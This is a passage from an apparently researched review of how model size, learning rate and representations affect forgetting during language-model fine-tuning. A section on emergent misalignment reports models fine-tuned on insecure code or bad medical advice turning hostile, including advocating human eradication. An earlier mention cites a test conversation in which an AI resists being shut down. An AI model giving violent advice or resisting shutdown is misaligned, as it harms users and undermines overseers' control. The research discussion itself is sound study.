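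The results at lower learning rates still give some support to size as the explanation. At a rate of 0.00003, the 160-million-parameter model forgot 14 times as much as the 12-billion-parameter one. But much of that difference may arise among the smallest models. Han and colleagues mention that on Korean, raising the rate from 0.00003 to 0.0001 improved learning by only 0.6% while roughly quadrupling forgetting. They appear to mean the 410-million-parameter model. If so, that model forgot only about 0.16 nats at 0.00003, not far above the 12-billion-parameter model's 0.10.

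Their results on other kinds of text fit this pattern. The 410-million and 1.4-billion-parameter models both trained on mathematics and on code at a learning rate of 0.00003. After mathematics, the smaller model forgot 0.043 nats and the larger one forgot 0.056. After code, they forgot 0.080 and 0.083. The larger model had more than three times as many parameters and less than a third of the tokens per parameter, and it forgot no less than the smaller one.

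### The link between learning and forgetting

A model that learns nothing new will usually forget nothing, so a comparison also has to consider how much each model learned. Kalajdzievski (2024) measured this link by fine-tuning the seven-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 on either instruction examples or 100 recent news articles, with LoRA ranks from 8 to 256. The measure of forgetting used the base model's predictions on Wikipedia text as the correct answers.

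Forgetting rose in a nearly straight line as the loss on the new data fell. Each fall of 0.1 nats in that loss came with a rise in forgetting of about 0.17 nats for the instructions and 0.11 for the news. The lines accounted for 95% and 97% of the variation. Kalajdzievski also fitted forgetting to the amount of training, with a formula of this form:

forgetting = s − c · [(a/P)^α + (b/T)^β]^ρ

P is the number of parameters that LoRA trains, T is the number of update steps, and the other letters are constants that depend on the data. As P or T grows, the part in square brackets shrinks, so forgetting rises towards a ceiling. The law relates forgetting to the amount of training rather than to model size, because P counts only the parameters LoRA adds and the base model was always the same.

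Kalajdzievski nevertheless used the straight-line result to explain why larger models forgot more in the study by Luo and colleagues, suggesting that the larger models had reached a lower loss on the new tasks. Kalajdzievski tested only one model size, so the result can't confirm this explanation. The 
suggestion does reveal a real gap in many comparisons, which don't report how well each model learned the new task. In the Korean comparison, the main table from Han and colleagues shows how much each model forgot but not how much Korean it learned, so readers can't tell whether the largest models forgot little because they had learned little.

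Kalajdzievski also concluded that stopping early or training fewer parameters could not avoid forgetting at a given level of learning. The experiments varied the rank and the number of steps but not the learning rate, and later work has shown that changing the learning rate can change how much a model forgets at a given level of learning.

### Why the learning rate matters even at equal learning

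In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) fine-tuned four models of about one billion parameters at a range of learning rates. They tracked the training loss and the average score on six general tests. At any given training loss, the models trained at higher rates had lower general scores, so two runs can learn the new data equally well but forget different amounts.

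To find out why, Rofin and colleagues varied the length of individual updates early in training. As a step got longer, the model's internal activations moved away from the base model's roughly in proportion, but the improvement in loss grew more slowly. Suppose that doubling a step doubles the movement but makes the improvement in loss only 1.5 times as large. Reaching the same loss with the longer steps then takes a third more movement. A small learning rate therefore reaches the target loss with less change to the activations.

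Marek and colleagues trained six-million-parameter models to the same loss on English and then to the same loss on Spanish. Lowering the learning rate during fine-tuning reduced forgetting up to a point, after which halving the rate doubled the number of steps without reducing forgetting further. A higher rate during pre-training also reduced later forgetting, so two base models with the same loss may respond differently to fine-tuning.

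A lower rate can also do more harm if training stops too soon. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reports results for Qwen3-14B-Base, a model without instruction tuning, after training on examples of worked reasoning.

| Training | Competition mathematics | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 14.7 | 64.2 |
| Learning rate 0.00005, one pass | 44.3 | 54.3 |
| Learning rate 0.00001, one pass | 28.7 | 40.5 |
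| Learning rate 0.00001, two passes | 39.0 | 41.6 |

After one pass, the model trained at the lower learning rate had learned less mathematics and had become much worse at following instructions. A second pass closed most of the gap in mathematics but recovered little of the loss in instruction-following. Researchers therefore need to try several learning rates and training lengths, because the lowest rate may give a poor result.

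### Two Llama models under two sets of settings

Joshi and colleagues show how much training settings can matter for models that people actually use. They trained Llama models with one billion and eight billion parameters either on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, or on following instructions. They compared a lower learning rate and smaller batches with settings based on earlier work. The table gives the gain on the training task and the average drop on five other tests, both in percentage points.

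| Training task | Settings | 1B: gain | 1B: loss elsewhere | 8B: gain | 8B: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Higher rate, large batches | 4.3 | 24.0 | 9.3 | 33.0 |
| General knowledge | Lower rate, small batches | 6.2 | 2.7 | 12.1 | −0.6 |
| Following instructions | Higher rate, large batches | 26.3 | 20.8 | 22.6 | 25.9 |
| Following instructions | Lower rate, small batches | 24.6 | 3.9 | 18.2 | 1.6 |

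The eight-billion-parameter model lost more points than the smaller one in both tasks at the higher learning rates, but fewer at the lower rates. At the lower rates, training it on general knowledge also slightly improved its performance outside that domain. Comparing these two models could therefore support opposite conclusions about size, depending on the learning rate.

Part of the reversal arises because the larger model started with higher scores and so had more to lose. At the higher rates, the smaller model lost 55% of its starting scores after training on general knowledge, and the larger model lost 59%. After training on instructions, they lost 45% and 44%. So any benefit of size did not show at the higher rates, but a modest benefit is possible at the lower ones. For both models, the change of settings made a much larger difference than the difference in size did.

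At high learning rates, scores fall much further on written tests than on multiple-choice tests, a gap already seen after the law training. Joshi and colleagues tried seven rates on three training tasks with Qwen2.5-7B. At the highest rate, average scores fell by 20 to 49 points on tests that required the model to write an answer, such as code, mathematics or a safe reply to a harmful request, but by only 3 to 8 points on multiple-choice tests. Comparing model sizes only on multiple-choice tests could therefore miss most of the harm from a badly chosen rate.

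### Comparing sizes fairly

The bar examination results for Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B come from a wider comparison in which Joshi and colleagues tuned each size separately on three tasks. They tried 21 combinations of learning rate and batch size for the smaller model and 18 for the larger. For each task, they kept the combination with the highest total of the new-task score and the average score on nine other abilities. The last column shows the average drop in score on those abilities, in points.

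| Training task | Model | New-task score before | New-task score after | Loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry questions | 7B | 33.9 | 68.6 | 1.4 |
| Chemistry questions | 14B | 43.0 | 69.5 | 1.3 |
| Using software tools | 7B | 41.2 | 69.8 | 2.8 |
| Using software tools | 14B | 61.9 | 69.4 | 1.6 |
| Bar examination | 7B | 49.7 | 73.0 | 9.9 |
| Bar examination | 14B | 56.6 | 76.5 | 5.3 |

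Once each model had suitable settings, both forgot little after the first two tasks. The larger model lost about half as much after the bar examination training, which is the clearest sign in these results that size helps. High learning rates still caused severe forgetting at 14 billion parameters, so the larger model also needed suitable settings.

The comparison also depends on how equal learning is defined. After training on software tools, the two models had almost the same score, but the smaller one had gained 28.5 points and the larger one only 7.5. The larger model looks better when the two are compared at the same final score, but worse when losses in other domains are divided by the gain, because it lost 0.21 points for each point gained, compared with 0.10 for the smaller model. Neither comparison is conclusive, because the last few points on a task may be harder to learn than the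 first. A careful study would report both the final score and the improvement, ideally over a range of training lengths.

Such a study would use models from one family and search for good settings at each size. It would then compare forgetting between models that had learned equally well, as the forgetting frontier does. Matching runs by loss alone would not be enough, because Rofin and colleagues found that a run with a needlessly high learning rate forgets more than it has to.

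Marek and colleagues came closest to this design. They compared small models with equal pre-training loss and found that the larger ones forgot less. The models also reached the same loss on the new text, so unequal learning cannot explain the result. Unequal pre-training might explain part of it, because larger models need less text to reach a given loss and so avoid some of the extra forgetting that comes with longer pre-training. Most of the experiments used models with at most 46 million parameters.

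*RL's Razor* used larger models and compared training methods by drawing frontiers from dozens of settings. It found the same trade-off at every model size. In a student poster, *Effects of Fine-Tuning on In-Distribution and Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Kapoor and Kotha also suggest that any benefit of scale is more likely to come from differences in optimisation than from capacity. However, they tested very simple networks, and the wider ones forgot more, so their results are weak evidence about language models.

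Tuning each size separately need not take many training runs. Joshi and colleagues tested a short search that starts with small batches and a middling learning rate. It tries a lower rate if other abilities have fallen by more than two points on average, and a higher one otherwise. For the seven-billion-parameter model, this took four combinations of settings per task instead of 21. The short search matched the full one for chemistry and software tools, but its settings for the bar examination were 2.7 points worse on the combined score.

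## Do more abstract representations protect other domains?

Differences in training explain much of the apparent benefit of size, but perhaps not all of it. Any remaining benefit may arise because larger models form more abstract representations, which is also how Al-Zuraiqi tried to explain the 20-billion-parameter result. A representation is the pattern of internal activations that a model produces for an input. Calling it "abstract" can mean two things.

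A larger model may represent different domains in different internal directions, so that training on one domain doesn't affect the others. Or it may use the same general features in many domains. For example, contracts and recipes both contain conditional steps, and a model might represent "do this only if that has happened" in the same way for both. Training on contracts would then also improve or worsen how the model handles recipes.

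We would expect narrow fine-tuning to have little effect on other domains if a model represents domains separately, but not if it shares representations between them. Al-Zuraiqi's "domain-agnostic representations" are shared, so even if large models have them, narrow fine-tuning could still harm other domains.

### How an update spreads

Suppose one part of a model computes a score w · h, where h is the representation of the input and w is a list of weights. An input from domain A has the representation a, and an input from domain B has the representation b. A training step on B adds some multiple of b to the weights, so w becomes w + cb. The score for the input from A then changes by

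(w + cb) · a − w · a = c(b · a)

If a and b are at right angles, b · a is zero and training on B has no effect on A. Otherwise, the score for A moves in proportion to b · a. The overlap determines how large the side effect is, while whether it is harmful depends on whether A needed the same change as B.

In a real model this happens in every layer, and training also changes the representations themselves, so the calculation is only a rough guide.

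### Trace overlap in image networks

Ramasesh and colleagues measured separation with a quantity called trace overlap. For two groups of images, A and B, it is

overlap = Tr(Σ_AB Σ_ABᵀ) / √[Tr(Σ_AA Σ_AAᵀ) × Tr(Σ_BB Σ_BBᵀ)]

Σ_AB is a table of the dot products between the representations of each image in A and each image in B. Σ_AA and Σ_BB are the same kind of table for pairs of images within A and within B. The trace, Tr, sums the squares of a table's entries.

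With one image in each group, the formula reduces to (a · b)² / (|a|² |b|²), the squared cosine of the angle between the vectors. If a is (1, 0) and b is (0, 1), the overlap is 0. If b is (1, 1) instead, the dot product is 1 and the squared lengths are 1 and 2, so the overlap is 0.5. If b is (2, 0), the vectors point the same way and the overlap is 1.

After training networks on Task A, Ramasesh and colleagues measured the overlap between representations in the layer just before the output, averaged over pairs of classes from different tasks. The average was 0.907 for a ResNet101 (a mid-sized image network) trained from scratch and 0.466 for a pre-trained one. For single vectors, those values would correspond to angles of about 18 and 47 degrees.

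Overlap fell with size in the pre-trained networks, both ResNets and vision transformers, but showed no clear decline in the networks trained from scratch. Likewise, larger networks forgot less only when they had been pre-trained. Vision transformers also had less overlap and forgot less than ResNets.

The match gives some support to the separation explanation, but it is a correlation across a small number of image classifiers. Ramasesh and colleagues call it "suggestive" and propose it only as a partial explanation. Pre-training and size also change many other properties of a network, and the researchers did not alter the overlap directly to see whether forgetting changed.

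Forgetting also may not rise steadily with overlap. Earlier work by some of the same researchers found that it was greatest at intermediate overlap. This makes sense if inputs that the network represents almost identically often need the same answer, because training on one task then also maintains the other. A fall from 0.907 to 0.466 could therefore move a network towards the point of greatest forgetting or past it, depending on where that point lies.

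### Components that two tasks share

In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) compared the parts of language models that different tasks rely on. They fully fine-tuned four models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters on sentiment classification, question answering and English-to-French translation, using two datasets for each task.

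To find which connections between the model's components mattered for a task, they ran the model on a normal input and on a copy with the key words masked. They ranked the connections by multiplying the change in each one's signal between the two runs by the sensitivity of the task score to that signal, and kept the top 400. As a check, they replaced the signals on those connections with the ones from the masked run, which cut performance by 79% to 86%. Doing the same to 400 random connections cut it by 44% to 67%.

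Li and colleagues then asked whether fine-tuning on one task harmed a different kind of task more when the two shared more of these connections. They report a positive correlation in all four models. The table gives averages and correlations calculated from the 24 task pairs in their appendix.

| Model | Average overlap | Average loss on the other task | Correlation between overlap and loss |
|---|---|---|---|
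| GPT-2, 124M | 35.9% | 30.1% | −0.06 |
| Qwen2, 0.5B | 33.6% | 46.8% | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 28.4% | 34.3% | 0.26 |
| Llama 2, 7B | 21.8% | 14.6% | −0.28 |

The appendix figures support the claim for the two middle models but not for the other two. Li and colleagues report a correlation of 0.5 for GPT-2, but it is near zero in these figures. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the largest loss (87.8%) occurred in the pair with the least overlap (3.5%).

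Across the four models, average overlap falls with size and the largest model loses least, as we would expect if larger models kept tasks more separate. But Li and colleagues kept 400 connections in every model, and because a larger model has far more connections, two tasks are less likely to have any in common by chance. They also trained the largest model for fewer passes through the data. Llama 2 could hardly get worse at sentiment classification, because its base scores on those two-option tests were close to 50%.

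An intervention by Li and colleagues gives better evidence than the correlations. They froze the components that two tasks shared and fine-tuned the rest of the model on one of the tasks. In all nine cases they tried, the model did 2.05% to 84.34% better on the other task than after ordinary fine-tuning. In Qwen2, for example, freezing the shared components during sentiment training raised the question-answering score by 83.82% relative to ordinary training.

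So changes to shared components probably cause some of the harm. It is unclear how much, because freezing any large part of a model limits how far training can change it. Li and colleagues do not report what happens when the same number of unrelated components are frozen, or how well the partly frozen models learned their new task. They ran this test only on the models with 0.5 billion and 1 billion parameters.

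Overlap did no harm when the tasks were alike. Training the 1-billion-parameter Llama on restaurant and business reviews raised its score on film reviews by 52%, with an overlap of 39.75%. Training it on translation lowered the film-review score by 13.8%, with an overlap of 34.5%. As in the weight-update calculation, a similar degree of sharing can help or hurt, depending on what the two tasks require.

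### Do representations become more abstract with size?

The most direct evidence comes from *influence functions*, which estimate how a model's output would change if a particular training sequence had been given more weight. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) applies the method to pre-trained models of several sizes. One test used a conversation in which an AI assistant says it does not want to be shut down. In an 810-million-parameter model, the 20 most influential training sequences all shared short runs of words with the conversation but had little or nothing to do with its meaning. In a 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential sequences shared few words with the conversation but had related themes.

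The study concludes that larger models usually generalise more abstractly, with the most abstract patterns in the middle layers. *Does Deep Learning Learn to Abstract?* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion by testing how well T5 and GPT-2 models carry abstract concepts from one task to another. The improvement in transfer over a control experiment grew with model size, and general pre-training was essential to it.

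These findings support the idea that domains share abstract representations. If a training sequence affects a large model's output on text with a similar theme but different words, fine-tuning should also affect text worded differently from its data. A large model might show less negative transfer than a small one when two domains share only vocabulary, but more when they share an underlying idea. Neither study tests this by fine-tuning models on one domain and measuring the loss on others.

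Larger models also store more domain-specific information. In *Understanding Domain Learning in Language Models Through Subpopulation Analysis*, Zhao, Ziser and Cohen trained small BERT models from scratch on Amazon reviews, some on five product categories and others on only one, such as books. They compared the internal representations of the two kinds of model using SVCCA, a measure of linear similarity where 1 is a perfect match. High similarity suggests that the general model represents books much as the books-only model does.

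The table gives their results for books, at their standard amount of data. Size is relative to BERT-base, which has 110 million parameters.

| Model size | First layer, all words | Last layer, general words | Last layer, book-related words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| 25% | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| 75% | 0.77 | 0.40 | 0.61 |
| 100% | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.66 |

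As the models grew from the 25% size upwards, the general model's representations of book-related words became more similar to the specialist's, but its last-layer representations of general words did not. Zhao and colleagues describe the larger general models as preserving something like a copy of each specialist. This resembles separation between domains, at least for domain-specific words.

Part of the similarity may arise because both models started from identical weights and training changed the representations of rare words less. The book-related words were rare, with a median of 43 occurrences against 1,440 for the general words. Zhao and colleagues note the strong link between word frequency and domain. They did not fine-tune the general models on one domain afterwards, so their results don't show whether the stored information would survive such training.

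A model can evidently share some features across domains and keep others separate. For example, it could use shared features for reasoning and sentence structure and separate ones for technical terms, so a finding that large models are "more abstract" is not enough to predict how much they will forget.

### Examples from another domain in the prompt

Negative transfer can also occur without any change to a model's weights. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reason Analogically via Cross-domain Prior Knowledge*, put solved examples from one reasoning test into the prompt and then asked questions from another. They used six tests, covering school mathematics, formal logic and law-school puzzles, and compared each score with the model's score without any examples.

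The results for Gemma 3 cover 25 combinations of source and target test. In the version summarised here, a separate model chose the examples closest in meaning to the question.

| Gemma 3 size | Combinations in which accuracy fell | Largest fall, points |
|---|---|---|
| 4B | 13 | 6.2 |
| 12B | 10 | 2.2 |
| 27B | 5 | 0.9 |

The contrast was sharper when Liu and colleagues chose examples by matching words instead. Examples chosen this way from ProntoQA, a set of artificial deduction problems, lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's score on another logic test by 19.7 points and the 12-billion-parameter model's by 9.0, but raised the largest model's by 6.3.

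Across the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, negative transfer was common in models with 3 to 7 billion parameters and much rarer in those with 12 to 32 billion. Liu and colleagues suggest that surface differences between the two tests disrupt smaller models, while larger ones pick out the reasoning the tests share. They propose a size threshold above which extra examples reliably help. But the 12-billion-parameter Gemma is above the threshold in one comparison and among the unstable smaller models in another, so a gradual trend fits the results better.

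The result supports the idea that larger models make better use of structure that domains share. Differences in starting scores do not explain the pattern, because the larger models started higher and had more room to drop.

However, it provides little evidence about forgetting. Unhelpful examples do harm only while they are in the prompt, whereas fine-tuning changes the weights for every later input. A model that can ignore an irrelevant example cannot ignore an irrelevant training step in the same way, because the training algorithm applies the update regardless. If anything, a model that easily finds common structure could carry more from its training data into other domains, including things its developers did not want.

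### Emergent misalignment

*Emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning on narrow harmful or faulty data makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations, provides a test of that possibility. In the original demonstration, researchers trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, and it began to give violent advice and argue for the eradication of humanity in conversations unrelated to programming.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) defines emergent misalignment by three conditions. Fine-tuning must cause the change in behavior, both the prompt and the bad content must lie outside the training domain, and the change must not simply be a loss of ability. The third condition separates emergent misalignment from forgetting as measured elsewhere. A model can keep all its skill in mathematics and coding and still become dishonest or hostile.

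If larger models keep domains apart, training them on insecure code should not worsen their behaviour outside coding. Schreiber and Goldstein tested this in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) on GPT-4o and 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. They used LoRA to train two copies of each model, one on insecure code and one on secure code. Each copy then completed 240 neutral sentence openings, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. Another model scored the completions from 0 to 10, where 10 meant fully acceptable behaviour.

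The table shows, for nine of the open models, how much lower the insecure copy scored than the secure copy in two training runs. Model sizes are total parameter counts.

| Model | Size | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671B | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671B | 1.34 | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235B | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120B | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70B | 0.99 | 2.06 |
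| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70B | 0.33 | −0.37 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 30B | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8B | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 4B | −0.28 | 0.28 |

The gap correlated with model size (r = 0.67). Among the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became significantly more misaligned in both runs, and GPT-4o also did. In this experiment, therefore, the change spread further in larger models.

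The trend depends heavily on a few very large models, as Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge. Across the nine open models below 200 billion parameters, the published figures give a correlation of only about 0.3, which is too weak to be informative in so small a group. The two 70-billion-parameter Llama models behaved quite differently. Schreiber and Goldstein also cite an earlier comparison of models between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters. The larger models in that comparison were somewhat less misaligned, but the trend was not statistically significant.

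In a repeat of the experiment with reckless medical advice, the correlation with size rose to 0.90, and this time every model tested became more misaligned. But many of the 240 sentence openings concern harm and human safety, which are close to the subject of bad medical advice, so some of that change may not count as spreading to another domain. A test of truthfulness on general questions, which is further from the training data, gave a correlation of 0.72.

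The medical results also show that misalignment can occur in models with fewer than 200 billion parameters. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, produced it in models with 7 to 14 billion parameters by training them on harmful advice, tutoring and other tasks. Any size threshold probably applies only to particular training data, such as insecure code.

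### More spread, or more training?

As with forgetting, the amount of training may explain part of the apparent effect of size. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model throughout training and found that misalignment usually appeared late, after the model had learned most of the coding task. By step 8 of 40, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the task but showed no significant misalignment. The 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model became misaligned in only one run, after step 32. If the largest models learn the task sooner, more of a fixed-length run remains after they have learned it.

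Even in a model as large as GPT-4o, cutting the learning rate to 3% of the default removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the gain on the coding task. Developers may therefore be able to avoid most of the extra spread in large models. Stopping early worked less well for medical advice, where misalignment appeared when the models were on average only 39% of the way through learning the task.

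A related experiment found a steadier trend with size, but the strength of the training signal may have varied there too. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) describes training Qwen3 models repeatedly on their own outputs, with the word "Excellent" as a fixed cue. Misalignment on harmful requests rose more at each larger model size, from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. The smaller models already complied more often before this training, which left less room for a rise. The paper also suggests that larger models respond more strongly to the cue, which makes their training signal stronger.

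### What determines where misalignment spreads

Representations seem to affect which prompts bring out the bad behaviour. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how close each test prompt was to the average of the training data in the base model's representations. The fine-tuned model behaved worse on closer prompts, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and misbehaviour across 12 combinations of model and dataset. The base model's representations could therefore be used to predict, before any fine-tuning, which prompts would bring out the bad behaviour.

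This agrees with the idea behind trace overlap, that training on one input mostly affects inputs with similar representations. The effect on a larger model then depends on which inputs it represents similarly. If it groups them by subject, training on bad medical advice should mainly affect its answers about medicine, but if it groups them by the kind of request, the damage could reach advice on any subject.

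Askin and colleagues found more evidence for the second pattern. They built a grid of three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) and four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising), trained models on harmful examples from one cell, and tested them on all the others. Misalignment spread more readily to other subjects within the same task than to other tasks. A developer who trained a model on faulty financial advice and checked only its financial summaries could miss most of the misalignment.

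In a companion experiment with artificial data and a model the size of the smallest GPT-2, misalignment spread more widely when the model had learned the task well beforehand. Larger models usually know more tasks well, which might help explain why misalignment spreads further in them. But the experiment covered only six artificial tasks, and Askin and colleagues did not vary the size of the model.

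Shared representations should let repairs spread as well as damage. Askin and colleagues found that training on good examples from almost any cell of the grid brought misalignment close to zero across the whole grid. However, such repairs can look faster than they are. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. At first, 40 safe examples seemed enough to restore good behaviour, and the model then resisted further risky training. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched their lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and risky training could misalign the model again.

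## Regularisation, spare capacity and how far the weights move

Al-Zuraiqi's other hypothesis was that, in a large enough model, training has a regularising effect. Regularisation is anything that keeps training from fitting the new data at the expense of everything else. Replay does this, as does a penalty for departing from the base model's predictions, but a developer has to add those. If size alone had a similar effect, larger models would forget less without any special care. That could happen in three ways:

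- A larger model may need smaller weight changes to learn the same task.
- The same weight change may do a larger model less harm.
- A larger model may have spare capacity, so it can store new material without overwriting the old.

### How many directions fine-tuning needs

The usual evidence for smaller changes is a quantity called *intrinsic dimension*. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, estimated it for a range of released models. Instead of training all D weights of a model, they trained a much shorter list of d numbers and spread its effect over all the weights:

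θ = θ₀ + P(z)

θ₀ is the list of the base model's weights, z is the list of d trainable numbers (all zero at the start), and P is a fixed random map that turns those d numbers into D weight changes. With d = 200, every weight can change, but the model can move in only 200 independent directions. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest d that reaches 90% of the score from ordinary fine-tuning. If ordinary fine-tuning gives 85% accuracy, for example, the target is 76.5%.

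The table gives the estimates for two tasks: judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, and judging whether two questions do. The "scaled" version also learns how strongly to change each layer.

| Model | Sentences, simple map | Sentences, scaled map | Questions, simple map | Questions, scaled map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1,861 | 1,608 | 9,295 | 8,030 |
| BERT-Large | 2,493 | 1,037 | 1,389 | 1,200 |
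| RoBERTa-Base | 1,000 | 896 | 1,389 | 896 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 322 | 207 | 774 | 774 |

The larger model of each pair needed fewer directions in seven of the eight comparisons. The number also tended to fall with size across a wider set of models, though their developers pre-trained them in different ways. Aghajanyan and colleagues wanted to train one kind of model at many sizes but could not afford to.

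Even a clean trend would not show that larger models change less. Intrinsic dimension counts the directions in which the weights need to move to learn a task, and they could move a long way in a single direction. The experiments also did not test whether the models got worse at other tasks.

### How far the weights move

There is a theoretical reason to expect shorter distances in wide networks, which have many units in each layer. Many weights contribute to each output, so each weight has to move only slightly to change it. If the weights barely move, the output is almost a straight-line function of the change:

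f(x; θ₀ + Δ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · Δ

Here f is the network's output for the input x, Δ is the list of weight changes, and ∇f lists how sensitive the output is to each weight at the start of training. The network's internal features stay almost fixed. Researchers call this "lazy" training, and training that changes the features "rich".

Guha and Lakshman (2024), in *On the Diminishing Returns of Width for Continual Learning*, measured how far the weights moved in small image networks. They trained each network on pictures, then on the same pictures rotated by increasing angles. Relative to the size of the original weights, this distance fell roughly as a power of the network's width, with an exponent of −0.311 for handwritten digits and −0.12 for pictures of clothing. Doubling the width therefore reduced the distance by about 19% for digits and 8% for clothing.

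Forgetting fell much less than the distance the weights moved. The fitted curves imply that this distance fell by about 91% for digits and 60% for clothing as width increased from 32 to 65,536. Average forgetting fell from 37.7 to 26.7 points for digits, a reduction of 29%, and from 46.0 to 44.6 points for clothing, a reduction of 3%.

How far a language model's weights move also depends on how distance is measured. Total distance is the square root of the sum of the squared weight changes. If every weight changes by the same amount, as Adam's update rule roughly implies for steady gradients, a model with 100 times as many weights moves 10 times as far in total. A larger model could therefore change each weight less and still move further, so distance alone is not enough to determine which model forgets more.

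### From weight changes to forgetting

A standard approximation links the weight changes to the harm they do. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, apply it to the rise in a model's pre-training loss:

forgetting ≈ g · Δ + ½ ΔᵀHΔ

As before, Δ is the list of weight changes. The gradient g lists the slope of the pre-training loss with respect to each weight at the base model. The Hessian H is a square table of second derivatives, which describe the curvature of the loss, or how quickly those slopes change as the weights move.

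Suppose a model has two weights, g is (0.02, 0.01), and H is diagonal, with curvature 40 for the first weight and 2 for the second.

| Weight change Δ | g · Δ | ½ ΔᵀHΔ | Forgetting, nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.2) | 0.004 | 0.240 | 0.244 |
| (0.2, 0.1) | 0.005 | 0.810 | 0.815 |
| (0.05, 0.1) | 0.002 | 0.060 | 0.062 |

The weight changes in the first two rows are the same size, but the second is mostly in the sharply curved direction and does more than three times the harm. Halving the first row's change, as in the third row, cuts the harm to about a quarter.

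Long pre-training usually leaves g close to zero, so the curvature term dominates. This term is half the squared distance the weights move, multiplied by the curvature in that direction. A larger model could therefore forget less because its weights move a shorter distance or because its loss is flatter in the direction they move.

An experiment by Chavan and colleagues shows how much the direction of weight changes can matter. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on eight short examples until it predicted them almost perfectly. Ordinary training raised its loss on unrelated sentences by 13.0. Subspace tuning, which confined every update to the weakest 1% of directions in each weight matrix, raised it by 0.13, although both versions learned the examples about equally well. The experiment supports the general idea but does not test the formula, because the weakest directions of a weight matrix are not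 necessarily those in which the loss is flattest.

### Where the approximation fails

Watts and colleagues tested the formula on 60-million-parameter models fine-tuned on code. It usually predicted more forgetting than occurred, so it works better as a rough upper limit than as an estimate. The prediction was close at low fine-tuning learning rates but increasingly too high at larger ones, and it was also less accurate after longer pre-training.

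Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, tried to predict whether a model would forget individual facts. They fine-tuned models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters using LoRA. For each fact they tracked a margin, the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of the strongest wrong one, and counted the fact as forgotten when its margin fell below zero. They made small changes to the weights, measured how much each margin changed, and assumed that larger changes to the weights would have proportionally larger effects.

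Su and Zhang found that the method worked very well for small weight changes, with correlations of 0.974 to 0.998 between predicted and actual responses. But five preregistered predictions of forgetting all failed. In the 0.6-billion-parameter model, forgetting a fact took a weight change about 18 times larger than any they had used to check the method. They also prove that measurements near the starting weights cannot determine what happens that far away.

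They had more success with an upper bound on the probability of forgetting, which they could set for some facts before the run began. This bound held in all 112 conditions tested, but it covered only facts whose margin was large compared with how much the responses changed during training. A simpler bound that treated the responses as constant failed in 14 conditions.

These runs lasted only 40 or 80 steps and used plain gradient descent. With Adam, the responses stopped being proportional after about ten steps. Ordinary fine-tuning usually uses Adam for far more steps, so neither the near-linear view nor the curvature formula can be relied on to predict how much a model of a given size will forget.

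### Longer pre-training makes models more fragile

Whether the same weight change harms a larger model less depends on the curvature of the loss. Most of the direct evidence comes from varying the length of pre-training, and it shows that more pre-training data can counteract the effect of more parameters.

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, fine-tuned copies of OLMo-1B saved at different points in its pre-training. The base model improved throughout pre-training, but after instruction tuning, the copy pre-trained on 3 trillion tokens did worse than the copy pre-trained on 2.3 trillion, by up to 3% at following instructions and about 2% on general tests. The 3-trillion-token copy performed about as well as one with half as much pre-training.

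To find out why, they pre-trained models with 15 million to 90 million parameters on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens, then added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The same noise did more damage after longer pre-training. Adding noise involves no learning, so differences in learning cannot explain the result. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate gave the same pattern. They measured damage as the rise in perplexity. This measure understates the trend because the models with longer pre-training started from lower perplexities.

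In earlier work, Aghajanyan and colleagues found that intrinsic dimension changed in the opposite direction, falling steadily as they pre-trained a RoBERTa model. Longer pre-training may therefore make a new task easier to learn and old abilities easier to damage.

A lower learning rate can offset the fragility but may also limit learning. Springer and colleagues chose the best rate for the new task at each length of pre-training. In four of six tasks, general perplexity still got worse once pre-training passed a certain length.

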